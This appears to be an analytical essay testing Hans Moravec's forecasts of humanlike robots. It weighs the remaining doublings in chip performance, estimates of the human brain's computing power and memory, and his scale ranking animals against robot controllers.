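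Fetching data from memory takes time as well as energy. Processors sit idle until the data arrives, a problem engineers call the *memory wall* (Sharma, 2026, *How AI boom is exhausting memory supply, sending RAM prices soaring*). Manufacturers have responded with high-bandwidth memory, stacks of 12 to 16 layers placed right beside the processor. If stacking eventually let a processor read a bit from memory with as little energy as it takes to send one across a chip, about 0.6 picojoules, the energy per bit would fall eightfold, a gain of three doublings. Further gains would require software that fetches less data or chips that compute where the data is stored.

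### Factories and researchers

In the 1996 articles that Moravec answered, the supposedly prohibitive price of a new chip plant was a billion dollars. Samsung announced a $17 billion plant in Texas in 2021, and in 2024 TSMC put the cost of its first three Arizona plants at more than $65 billion, or about $22 billion each. The price has doubled roughly every six years. If that continues, a leading plant in 2050 will cost more than $350 billion.

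Moravec replied that cheaper plants could make the same circuits, though in smaller quantities and at a higher price per chip. This answers a claim that progress is physically impossible, but he conceded the point about price, which is what the first two premises are about. His better reply, which still holds, was that plants had become expensive because the industry had grown so large. Buyers spent $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, enough for almost three of TSMC's plants. But Moravec had also credited competition with speeding up the doubling, and the number of companies making the most advanced chips has fallen from more than twenty around 2000 to three.

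Research is getting more expensive too. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) estimates the effective number of researchers by dividing the research spending of chip companies and their equipment suppliers by the wages of highly educated workers. From 1971 to 2014 this number rose 18-fold, while chip density kept doubling every two years. Each researcher's contribution to the growth rate therefore halved about every ten years. The increase depends on whose spending is counted. It is eightfold on the narrowest industry-wide measure, 26-fold on the broadest, and about 350-fold for Intel alone.

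Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that it should surprise no one that the next doubling takes more people. After 25 doublings a chip is 32 million times as dense as it was, and the next doubling adds as much density as all the earlier ones combined. This is a fair criticism of treating exponential growth as normal, but it doesn't help Moravec, whose second premise requires exponential growth.

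If the trend that Bloom and colleagues found continues, doubling chip density every two years until 2050 will require research effort to grow to about five times its 2026 level by then. If the industry instead holds its effort at the 2026 level, and the difficulty depends on how dense chips already are, each doubling will take about 14% longer than the one before. If the first takes two years, the industry would complete about seven doublings by 2050 instead of twelve. More automation of chip design might help, but companies were automating design throughout the period studied and still needed 18 times as many researchers by the end.

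### Faster software

*There's plenty of room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) accepts that silicon transistors cannot get much smaller, but argues that better software, algorithms and chip designs can keep performance growing. Software can waste much of a machine's capacity. In one test, a simple Python program took almost six hours to multiply two large grids of numbers. A version in C, a faster language, with its steps reordered and spread across all the machine's processors, took 0.4 seconds on the same hardware, a gain of about 50,000-fold, or almost sixteen doublings.

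A programmer can only make that gain once. The fast version already ran at 42% of the machine's top speed, so at most a factor of 2.4 remained. Neural networks mostly run on code that specialists have already tuned like this, so a robot that depends on them has little left to gain from more tuning. A better algorithm could still save a lot of computation, for instance by doing the same job with a smaller network, but nobody can predict when such discoveries will come. *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* describes the gains to come as "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns, which makes them a poor basis for a forecast that needs steady doubling.

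### The shortages of 2026

Computer memory became much more expensive in 2026. The contract price of a common 2-gigabyte memory chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. Revenue from DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, was 369% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, while the amount shipped grew by only about 4%.

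This happened because AI companies were outbidding everyone else for the same chips that factories had been making before, not because of a physical limit. Sharma reports that making one bit of high-bandwidth memory takes the factory capacity needed for about three bits of ordinary memory. Leong (2025) writes in *NVIDIA's Shift To Smartphone-Style Server Memory Could Double DRAM Costs* that memory makers had also invested too little in new plants after a slump. Plants take years to build, and the head of the memory company TeamGroup expects supply to catch up with demand in the second half of 2028 at the earliest, according to Sözcü's *Parasını verseler de alamayacaklar*.

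A price shock can still delay the point at which a price forecast comes true. Moravec put the brain's memory at 100 million megabytes, which would take 50,000 of these chips. They would have cost $435,000 in October 2025 and $2.4 million eleven months later, so the price doubled two and a half times when it was forecast to fall.

Electricity has also been scarce where companies want to build data centres. In PJM, the largest power grid in the United States, the price of reserving generating capacity rose from $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $329 for 2026–27. For a 700-watt chip, the higher rate comes to about $84 a year. Ho and colleagues calculated that five years of electricity for an H100 cost about $3,000, a tenth of the chip's price in 2023. Higher electricity prices have therefore added little to the cost of computing so far, and the bigger problem for a data centre is waiting for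 a grid connection. Such delays could slow the training of robot software, but they hardly affect a controller that runs on a battery.

Electricity would matter more if chips kept getting cheaper without becoming more efficient. Even if the H100 were free, the electricity to run it would keep the cost of computing at about one-eleventh of its 2023 level, a gain of only three and a half doublings in computing per dollar.

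### How many doublings are left

The limits apply to different quantities, so their doublings can't be added together.

| Limit | Doublings left | Counted from |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor density on the industry roadmap to 2037 | 0.7 | The 3-nanometre process |
| Transistor density with the smallest plausible transistors | 3.4 to 8.5 | The 3-nanometre process |
| Operations per joule on conventional chips | 7.7 (range 5.4 to 10) | The H100 of 2022 |
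| Operations per joule at Landauer's minimum | 12 to 19 | The H100 of 2022 |
| Bits read from memory per joule, with memory stacked on the processor | 3 | Separate memory chips |
| Transistor density with research effort held constant | 7 by 2050 | 2026 |

Factory costs set no fixed number, because what a company can afford to build depends on what it can sell.

Computing power would double fourteen times between 2022 and 2050 if it doubled every two years, and twenty-eight times if it doubled every year. The energy efficiency of conventional chips probably can't double even fourteen times. How much this weakens Moravec's forecast depends on how much computing a brain really does. By his own figure, efficiency would have to double fewer than two times beyond the H100's to match the brain's computing on 20 watts. If the true figure is a thousand times higher, efficiency would have to double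 about twelve times, which is probably more than conventional chips can reach.

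## How much computing power would match a human brain

Published estimates of the computing power of a human brain range from 10^11 to 10^43 operations per second, mostly because people have answered different questions. Moravec asked how fast a computer must be to do what the brain does, by whatever method suits a computer. Others have asked how fast it must be to simulate the brain's cells, or even its molecules. Simulation takes far more computing power. A pocket calculator can add as well as a person, but simulating every neuron of a person doing a sum would take a very large computer.

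### The retina calculation

In *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, Moravec (1998) started from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already programmed computers to do a similar job. The retina has about 100 million neurons (nerve cells). Light-sensitive cells pass signals through layers of other cells to about a million ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Each fibre covers one small patch of the image and, in Moravec's account, signals either a difference in brightness across the patch, which marks an edge, or a change in brightness over time, which marks motion.

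He calculated the equivalent computing speed as follows:

1. The retina makes a million detections in each image, one for each fibre.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to make one such detection, so it needs 100 million for the whole image.
3. The retina processes about ten images a second, so a computer needs a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS, to keep up.

The last two steps are imprecise. People can no longer tell separate frames apart above roughly ten images a second, but they can see a light flicker at up to about 50 flashes a second, as Carlsmith notes in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Using 50 instead of ten would multiply the answer by five. In 2000, Moravec estimated that one detection takes a few hundred instructions, which would double or triple the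 answer.

### Scaling up to the whole brain

Moravec then took the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, and multiplied the retina's 1,000 MIPS by that ratio to get 100 million MIPS. He later compared weights instead. A 1,500-gram brain is 75,000 times as heavy as a 0.02-gram retina, which gives 75 million MIPS, and he rounded this up. He called the step from retina to brain "a risky extrapolation".

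Published figures for the weight of the retina differ by a factor of twenty, which is a problem for Moravec's method. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which gives a volume under 0.05 cubic centimetres. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, whose figures Carlsmith reports, gave it an area of 2,500 square millimetres and a thickness of 0.16 millimetres, which gives 0.4 cubic centimetres. With Sarpeshkar's figures, the brain is only 3,750 times as large as the retina, and Moravec's method gives less than 4 million MIPS.

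A rough check suggests that the retina's true size is closer to Sarpeshkar's figure. The inside of an eyeball is about 22 millimetres across, and the retina covers a little over 70% of it, or about 1,100 square millimetres. This is more than ten times the area Moravec allowed. At Sarpeshkar's thickness, the retina's volume is 0.18 cubic centimetres. The brain is about 8,500 times as large, which corresponds to 8.5 million MIPS. With a better measurement of the retina, Moravec's method therefore probably gives about a tenth of his figure.

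Counting neurons gives a similar result. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, nearly a thousand times as many as the retina, which implies about 1 million MIPS. Excluding its light-sensitive cells, the retina has only tens of millions of neurons, and the ratio rises to several thousand. Carlsmith therefore puts the ratio at 1,000 to 10,000, or 1 million to 10 million MIPS.

Moravec rejected neuron counts as a measure of the brain's computing power in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998), an exchange that opens with comments from the economist Robin Hanson. He argued that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, using the same energy and materials, so it should maximise computing per unit of volume, whatever the number of neurons. A single neuron with ten thousand synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another, might do as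 much computing as 50 neurons with 50 synapses each.

This is a fair argument against counting neurons, but it doesn't establish a ratio of 100,000. If evolution economises on energy, energy use is a natural comparison. Carlsmith puts the brain's energy use at about 4,000 times the retina's, which gives 4 million MIPS, although that ratio relies on Sarpeshkar's higher estimate of the retina's weight. If synapses do most of the computing, the brain's 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses and the retina's perhaps 1 billion give 100 million to 1 billion MIPS, but Carlsmith could not tell where the retina's count came from. Scaling up the retina's 1,000 MIPS can therefore give anything from 1 million to 1 billion MIPS for the brain, depending on the measure used.

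### The check against Deep Blue

Moravec also cited chess as support. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, even though Moravec rated the machine's power at chess at 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. The two figures are consistent if Kasparov could apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency, which Moravec thought plausible for Kasparov and "hardly anyone else".

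But nobody has measured Kasparov's efficiency. If a brain's computing power were 10 million MIPS, his efficiency would have been 30%, and if it were 10 billion, 0.03%, and either could be true. The comparison with Deep Blue rules out only figures below 3 million MIPS, because Kasparov would then have needed more than his whole brain. Even this assumes that playing at his level takes as much computing as Deep Blue used.

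Later chess programs showed that grandmaster-level play doesn't require Deep Blue's computing power. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with a grandmaster-level score while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second. If 200 million positions a second correspond to 3 million MIPS, then 20,000 correspond to 300 MIPS. The chess check could have started from either figure, so it gives almost no support to the estimate of the brain's computing power.

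### Sandberg's objections

Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, thought Moravec's brain estimates "fairly robust" but raised several objections in the peer commentary. One was that the retina is a poor sample of the brain. The retina is flat, highly optimised and largely uniform in structure, whereas the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network that may do far more computing.

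Moravec agreed that the retina was atypical and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing computer equivalent for one. He thought his figure might be too high, because vision is so important that evolution may have packed more computing into the retina than into average brain tissue. But he thought it might also be too low, because the retina has to be thin enough for light to pass through, while the rest of the brain has no such constraint and may have evolved better designs.

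Sandberg also objected to the scaling. He put the brain at 10^11 to 10^12 neurons, 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina, and concluded that 100 million MIPS might be "one or two orders of magnitude too small". He had the direction wrong, because multiplying the 1,000 MIPS for the retina by his ratio gives 1 million to 10 million MIPS, which would make Moravec's estimate ten to a hundred times too large.

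Another of Sandberg's calculations gives a higher figure. It treats cortical columns, which are groups of neighbouring neurons, as single units. He assumed that the cortex has about 10^8 columns, each with about 100 neurons. If each column connects to 1% of the others, there are 10^14 links. If each link carries 100 brief electrical pulses (spikes) per second, and each spike takes one instruction, a computer would need 10^16 instructions per second. This is 10^10 MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

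The result depends heavily on the size of a column. Carlsmith cites 1,000 to 10,000 cells per column. With 1,000 neurons in each, there would be a tenth as many columns and, with the same 1% of possible connections, a hundredth as many links. The answer would drop to 100 million MIPS, the same as Moravec's estimate.

Moravec replied that counting spikes was the wrong approach anyway, because the amount of useful computing depends heavily on how a system is built. He gave a similar answer to Paul Hughes, another commentator, who thought that microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside each neuron, might raise the estimate at least a hundredfold. The main advantage of Moravec's retina calculation is that it compares what goes into the retina with what comes out, so it already covers every mechanism inside, known or unknown. The drawback is that it requires knowing everything the retina does.

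### What the retina calculation leaves out

Moravec's 100 instructions per detection cover only the retina's detection of edges and motion. Carlsmith lists other functions that neuroscientists have found. The retina also anticipates where a moving object will be, responds when an expected flash does not appear, adjusts to changes in the light, and suppresses signals while the eye jumps between points.

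More recent models suggest that much more computing power is needed. Researchers have trained neural networks to predict the spikes that ganglion cells produce when an animal's retina is shown natural images. Carlsmith estimates that a 2019 network by Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues needs about 10^7 FLOP/s per ganglion cell, and that a 2017 network by Eleanor Batty and colleagues needs about 10^8. Moravec's figure works out at 1,000 instructions per second per cell. For a million cells, the networks would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's estimate. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

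These figures are weak evidence that the brain needs that much computing power. Predicting each cell's spikes is harder than finding edges, and a robot might never need to do it. The computation per cell also depends on how many cells share the network. The 2019 network takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to predict a single cell, but only slightly more in total to predict 2,500, because most of the computation happens in layers that all the cells share. Nobody knows how far such sharing could go in a model of the full retina. But the networks handled only small black-and-white images and still failed to predict some of the cells' behaviour, so a complete model might need more computation.

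Estimates based on other parts of the brain are close to Moravec's. The inventor Ray Kurzweil derived 10^14 calculations per second from programs that locate sounds, and 10^15 from a simulation of part of the cerebellum, a region that helps to coordinate movement. The engineer Eric Drexler reached 10^15 FLOP/s in 2019 by comparing neural networks for image recognition, speech and translation with the brain regions that do similar work. These results weaken the objection that the retina isn't typical of the brain. But such comparisons are possible only for tasks that computers can already do, so the estimates may not hold for other tasks.

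### Counting spikes and synapses

Carlsmith, a philosopher who consulted more than 30 experts, compared four ways of estimating the brain's computing power. One is to scale up from a part of the brain, as Moravec did. Carlsmith gives this less weight than the mechanistic method, which adds up the computing needed to model the brain's signals in enough detail to reproduce its performance.

The estimate starts with the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. On average, each receives between one spike every ten seconds and one spike a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 spikes cross synapses every second. Older estimates often assumed 100 spikes a second, but the brain doesn't have enough energy for that rate. According to a 2003 calculation by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie, neurons in the cortex that averaged just 1.8 spikes a second would use more energy than the whole brain normally does.

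In the simplest model, a spike raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by a fixed amount, which takes one addition. Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations per spike in case the details of the synapse matter. This gives

10^13 to 10^15 spikes per second × 1 to 100 operations = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

The computer also has to calculate when each neuron fires. A very simple model of a neuron, updated 100 times a second, takes about 100 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations for the electric currents through a neuron's membrane, takes about a million. For 100 billion neurons, that again comes to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith estimates that learning needs computing power in the same range, and expects slower or less precise signals, such as chemicals that drift between cells, to add little. Since these are order-of-magnitude figures, he keeps 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s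 as the total.

The most important assumption is that a synapse needs no computation until a spike arrives. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at each step of simulated time. At a thousand steps a second, even one operation per synapse per step takes 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s.

The method can also greatly overestimate the computing power needed. Carlsmith imagines applying it to a V100, an Nvidia chip with about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might count one operation per transistor per tick and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Individual neurons might likewise be too fine a level of detail, since the brain seems to use large groups of unreliable neurons to represent a single quantity, which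 a computer could store as one number.

### Bounds from energy and communication

Carlsmith's third method sets an upper limit using Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit, which is 3.0 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature (about 310 kelvins). A brain that runs on 20 watts can therefore erase at most 6.7 × 10^21 bits a second. Sandberg's 2016 limit of 1.6 × 10^22 is higher because he used less than half the energy per bit that the formula gives. Carlsmith thinks the computing power needed to match a brain is unlikely to exceed this kind of bound, though he doesn't consider the argument conclusive. One reason for caution is that the bound applies to the brain itself, and a computer that imitated the brain inefficiently could need more operations.

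The fourth method is based on communication between neurons. AI Impacts, a research group, estimated how often signals pass between neurons and compared this with a measure of how fast computers pass data around a network. It then assumed that brains have the same ratio of communication to arithmetic as computers, which gives 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Nothing in the calculation shows that this assumption is true, and Carlsmith reports the figure without vetting it.

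Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, and he puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at less than 10%. Both estimates assume the right software, which he says may be very hard to create. They reflect his personal confidence, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

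His central figure is ten times Moravec's, a small gap given how uncertain both are. He doesn't claim that 10^15 is the minimum. He compares the problem to working out how many bricks a bridge needs by studying the only bridge in town. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but a better design might use far fewer.

### How complicated a single neuron is

Moravec's total works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He accepted that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. His figure was for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

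In work first released in 2019 and published in 2021, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tested how hard it is to reproduce one neuron exactly. They fed random inputs to the synapses of a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell, a common type of large neuron in the cortex, and recorded its voltage and spikes. They then trained neural networks to predict both to the millisecond. Small networks failed, and the one that succeeded, according to Carlsmith, had seven layers with 128 channels each.

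Much of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, molecules at the synapses whose effect on the neuron depends on its voltage and lasts a relatively long time. When the researchers removed the currents these receptors produce, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

The seven-layer network does about 9 million multiplications and as many additions to simulate one millisecond of a neuron's activity, or about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. That is 20 million times what Moravec allowed per neuron. Simulating 100 billion neurons this way would take 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives less than a 10% chance that matching the brain requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

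It doesn't follow that the brain performs that much useful computing. The researchers said that a smaller network might be enough. They were also copying another computer model, which may include details that don't affect the brain's performance or omit some that do. And a system can be hard to predict without being a powerful computer. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which forecasters need a supercomputer to predict but which can't do a supercomputer's work.

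As a better test, the researchers proposed teaching a living neuron a task that a network of this size can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. If the neuron learned the task, that would be strong evidence that single neurons compute far more than Moravec's estimate allows.

### Simulating the brain itself

In 2008 Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for whole brain emulation, the copying of a particular brain in software. An emulation has to reproduce the mechanisms that make the brain work, and the computing power needed depends on how much detail it includes. According to Carlsmith's report of their figures, a model of the average activity of groups of neurons needs 10^15 FLOP/s, and a model with individual spikes needs 10^18. Including the brain's metabolism raises the figure to 10^25, and following the random behaviour of single molecules raises it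 to 10^43.

Most participants at a 2007 workshop on emulation expected the necessary level of detail to lie between individual spikes and metabolism. The computing power required varies by a factor of ten million across that range, and the participants were not a random sample of neuroscientists. The figure for spikes is also uncertain. Carlsmith notes that the method used elsewhere in the roadmap would multiply 10^15 synapses by ten operations per step and a thousand steps a second, which gives 10^19 operations a second.

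More computing power alone would not be enough to emulate a brain. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, no simulation behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations, and he didn't think a shortage of computing power was the main obstacle. Researchers still lacked measurements of how individual cells behave.

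### The estimates compared

A 2009 post from the Foresight Institute, an organisation that promotes advanced technology, gives a much lower figure of about 10^11 operations per second. The figure is based on the artificial intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky's repeated claim that existing computers were fast enough, and on the assumption that he meant the best personal computers of 2007. The post includes no calculation by Minsky to support his claim.

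| Estimate | Operations per second | What the computer has to reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Minsky, as the Foresight Institute interprets him | 10^11 | Human intelligence, by any method |
| Retina scaled by neuron count | 10^12 to 10^13 | The brain's functions, by any method |
| Retina scaled by volume (Moravec) | 10^14 | The brain's functions, by any method |
| Spikes and synapses (Carlsmith) | 10^13 to 10^17 | Signals between neurons, in enough detail to match the brain's performance |
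| Cortical columns (Sandberg) | 10^16 | Signals between groups of neurons |
| Communication (AI Impacts) | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | Nothing specific; it assumes that brains and computers have similar proportions |
| Neural network models of the retina, scaled up | 10^16 to 10^20 | The spikes that each part of the brain sends out |
| Emulation with individual spikes (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10^18 | The activity of every neuron and synapse |
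| Seven-layer network for each neuron | 2 × 10^21 | The voltage and spikes of every neuron, to the millisecond |
| Emulation of single molecules (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10^43 | The brain's chemistry |

Moravec's brain equivalent has to match only the brain's functions. The high figures at the bottom of the table therefore don't refute his estimate, since a robot doesn't need to reproduce the voltage of a neuron to clear away dishes. The high figures would matter if nobody could work out what the brain's circuits do and copying them in detail was the only way to get their abilities.

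A reasonable range for the computing power needed to match the brain's functions alone is 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. Moravec's estimate of 10^14 is towards the lower end of this range and is still plausible, although his derivation has two flaws. He probably overestimated the ratio of brain to retina by about a factor of ten, which would make his estimate too high, but he also left out much of what the retina does, which would lower it.

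### How much memory the brain has

Besides speed, a computer would need enough memory to hold what a brain has learned. Moravec assumed that memories are stored mainly in the strengths of synapses and allowed one byte per synapse. At that rate, the brain's 100 trillion synapses hold 10^14 bytes, or 100 million megabytes.

He noticed that this gives one megabyte for each MIPS, the same ratio as in most computers since the earliest ones, and took the agreement as support for both estimates. The support is weak, because he explained the ratio in computers by what customers want: a machine with one megabyte per MIPS can run through its whole memory in about a second, which is convenient for people. He also gave examples of machines with very different ratios, such as video processors and time-lapse cameras, so a brain with a different ratio wouldn't have counted against his estimates.

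Measurements suggest that a synapse stores less than a byte. Carlsmith collected estimates ranging from a quarter of a bit to about five bits per synapse, and one 2015 study found at least 4.7 bits. Storing a quarter of a bit in each of 10^14 synapses gives a total of about 3 terabytes (3 million megabytes), while 4.7 bits in each of 10^15 synapses gives about 590 terabytes. Moravec's figure of 100 terabytes falls between the two.

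A detailed simulation would need more, because it must also record which neurons each synapse connects. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, more than four times the number Moravec allowed for a synapse's strength. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a simulation the size of a human brain, storing the synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes. He didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the brain's wiring at every time step.

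Memory may be harder to provide than processing speed. Nvidia's H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, which matches Carlsmith's central estimate, but it has only 80 gigabytes of memory. Holding Moravec's 100 terabytes would take 1,250 of these chips. Reading the data fast enough is also a problem, though a smaller one. If 10^14 spikes cross synapses each second and the computer has to fetch one byte for each, it must read 100 terabytes a second, about thirty times what one H100 can read.

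## Comparing robots with fish, lizards, mice and monkeys

Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS for the human brain is the top of a scale that also includes insects, fish and other mammals. In *Power rating of natural and artificial thinkers*, Moravec (1998) placed animals and machines on one chart, according to the speed and memory of the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic their behaviour. Nobody had programmed a computer to mimic a mouse, so Moravec calculated the animал ratings rather than measuring them. He used them to forecast what robots could do as their controllers got faster.

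### The stages and what each robot was to do

Moravec gave one set of speeds in 1999, and Moravec gave another in 2003.

| Animal | MIPS (1999) | MIPS (2003) | What a robot with this speed was to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guppy | 1,000 | 1,000 | Find its way reliably through unfamiliar buildings, for example to deliver goods or clean floors |
| Lizard | 5,000 | 10,000 | Do almost any simple chore by following a fixed program |
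| Mouse | 100,000 | 300,000 | Get better at its work through reward and punishment |
| Monkey | 5 million | 10 million | Learn quickly by rehearsing in an internal simulation |
| Human | 100 million | 300 million | Reason abstractly and generalise |

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) explained the stages with the example of a robot that bangs its elbow while making beef Stroganoff in a cramped kitchen. At the lizard stage, the robot follows a program that lists the steps in order, so it bangs its elbow every time. The owner has to find it another place to work or ask the software company for a fix.

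At the mouse stage, the program offers alternatives for each step, such as chopping with the right hand or the left. Each has a weight, a number that determines how likely the robot is to choose it. Some programs detect trouble, such as collisions, and lower the weights of whatever the robot has just done. Others raise the weights when the robot finishes a job efficiently or its batteries are well charged. Suppose, for example, that both hands start with a weight of 1, each collision halves the weight of the right hand, and the robot chooses in proportion to the weights. The chance that it uses its right hand falls from a half to a third after one collision, and to a ninth after three. Engineers now call this kind of method reinforcement learning.

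The drawback is that the robot has to hit the cabinet several times before it learns. At the monkey stage, the robot first cooks the meal many times in a simulation of the kitchen and its own body. A simulated collision changes the weights just as a real one would. The simulation has to include much that the robot can't see, such as what kitchen cupboards usually contain and how hard to turn a tap.

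By 1999 Moravec wanted the simulation to include people too, with their beliefs, goals and preferences. If someone asked the robot why there were candles on the table, it could consult the simulation and answer that it had put them there because its owner liked candlelit dinners. He thought this would give the robot "a kind of consciousness", though one limited to concrete situations. The human stage would add a reasoning program that could use the simulation.

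### Checking the speeds against brain weight

Moravec's rule for converting brains into computing speed was 50,000 MIPS per gram, which he got by dividing the retina's 1,000 MIPS by its supposed weight of 0.02 grams. A mouse's brain weighs about 0.4 grams, so a mouse should need

0.4 × 50,000 = 20,000 MIPS.

Moravec's figure for the mouse was 100,000 MIPS in 1999 and 300,000 MIPS in 2003. By his rule, the first corresponds to a 2-gram brain, about the size of a rat's, and the second to a 6-gram brain.

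Some of the other speeds fit the rule better. Moravec's 2003 weight for a guppy's brain, 0.01 grams, gives 500 MIPS, half the figure in the table. The 1999 figure for a monkey corresponds to a 100-gram brain, not much heavier than a rhesus monkey's. But the humanlike robot's 300 million MIPS would correspond to a 6-kilogram brain. The 2003 article puts the 1,500-gram human brain at almost 100 million MIPS, and Moravec did not explain why the robot needed three times as much. Correcting the weight of the retina wouldn't remove these discrepancies, because it would change every result of the rule by the same factor.

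When Moravec updated the 1999 article in 2008, he raised the guppy to 10,000 MIPS and the lizard to 20,000 but left the mouse at 100,000 and the monkey at 5 million. He now put the guppy's brain at 0.1 grams, ten times his earlier figure, although the earlier figure is more realistic for a fish a few centimetres long. He had described personal computers with 1,000 MIPS as a match for a guppy in 2003, but in 2008 he described ones with 10,000 MIPS that way. This change makes the forecast harder to test. If a 1,000-MIPS robot can't do what a guppy can, that counts against the 2003 figures but not the 2008 ones.

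The error in the mouse figure makes little difference to the timetable. A factor of five is 2.3 doublings and a factor of fifteen is 3.9, so at one to two years per doubling, computers fast enough for a mouselike robot should have arrived two to eight years earlier than the table implies.

### Neuron counts in mammals and birds

The rule also assumes that a gram of brain does the same amount of computing in every animal. In 2005, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleague Roberto Lent published a method that made it possible to check one part of this assumption, the number of neurons in a gram. Researchers dissolve brain tissue until only the cell nuclei remain, suspended in liquid. They then stain the nuclei that came from neurons and count them in small samples. Seweryn Olkowicz, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues applied the method to birds in 2016.

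The last two columns below convert the results into computing speed, first by Moravec's weight rule and then by neuron count, with the human brain set at 100 million MIPS.

| Animal | Brain weight (grams) | Neurons | MIPS by weight | MIPS by neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 0.4 | 71 million | 20,000 | 83,000 |
| Raven | 14 | 2.2 billion | 700,000 | 2.6 million |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 | 3.1 billion | 1 million | 3.6 million |
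| Capybara | 76 | 1.6 billion | 3.8 million | 1.9 million |
| Rhesus monkey | 87 | 6.4 billion | 4.4 million | 7.4 million |
| Human | 1,500 | 86 billion | 75 million | 100 million |
| African elephant | 4,600 | 257 billion | 230 million | 300 million |

The capybara, a rodent as heavy as a large dog, has a brain more than five times as heavy as a raven's but with fewer neurons. It therefore ranks far above the raven by Moravec's rule but below it by neuron count. Ravens and other members of the crow family make tools and hide food from thieves, and parrots are also good at solving problems, so neuron counts seem the better guide for these animals. In his reply to Sandberg, Moravec rejected neuron counts as a measure of computing, but his 1999 figure for the mouse is much closer to the neuron-count result than to the result of his own rule.

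Humans have neither the largest brains nor the most neurons. An elephant's brain is three times as large as a person's and has three times as many neurons. One reply is that the location of the neurons matters. About 98% of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, and its cortex has about 5.6 billion, compared with 16 billion in a human cortex. But if location matters, a single figure for the whole brain is not enough to determine what an animal can do.

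Moravec replied differently in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), where he wrote that modern man is "probably not the most individually intelligent animal on the planet". He thought people had pulled ahead through culture, which lets them pass on what they learn. This is consistent with a scale that ranks elephants above people, but it makes computing speed a poorer guide to the human stage, since a robot as fast as a human brain would also need what people get from culture. Moravec partly allowed for this, because he expected his humanlike robots to need an education.

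### Animals do not form a single ladder

Lizards and mice share ancestors that lived more than 300 million years ago, and both have been evolving for equally long since then. Mice did not evolve from lizards, although a list that runs from fish to lizard to mouse to monkey can suggest that each animal is an improved version of the one before.

Intelligence also evolved on branches that the list leaves out. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) note that the last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses use tools and have good memories. Moravec described a film in which divers gave an octopus a lobster in a corked fishbowl. The octopus probed the bowl, went back to its den several times, and finally came out and pulled the cork. He also noted that birds do some kinds of learning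 with parts of the forebrain that mammals lack, while mammals rely on the cortex for these.

Moravec saw this variety as good news, because if evolution had produced intelligence several times, it might not be so hard to build. His scale does not strictly require animals to form a single line of progress either, since an octopus and a mammal can have the same computing speed even if their brains work differently. But the table also matches each speed with a particular skill, and animals don't acquire the skills in that order. Learning from punishment, for example, does not begin with mice. In the 1980s Eric Kandel and colleagues trained the sea slug *Aplysia*, which has about 20,000 neurons, to pull in its gill at a light touch by giving it an electric shock just after the touch.

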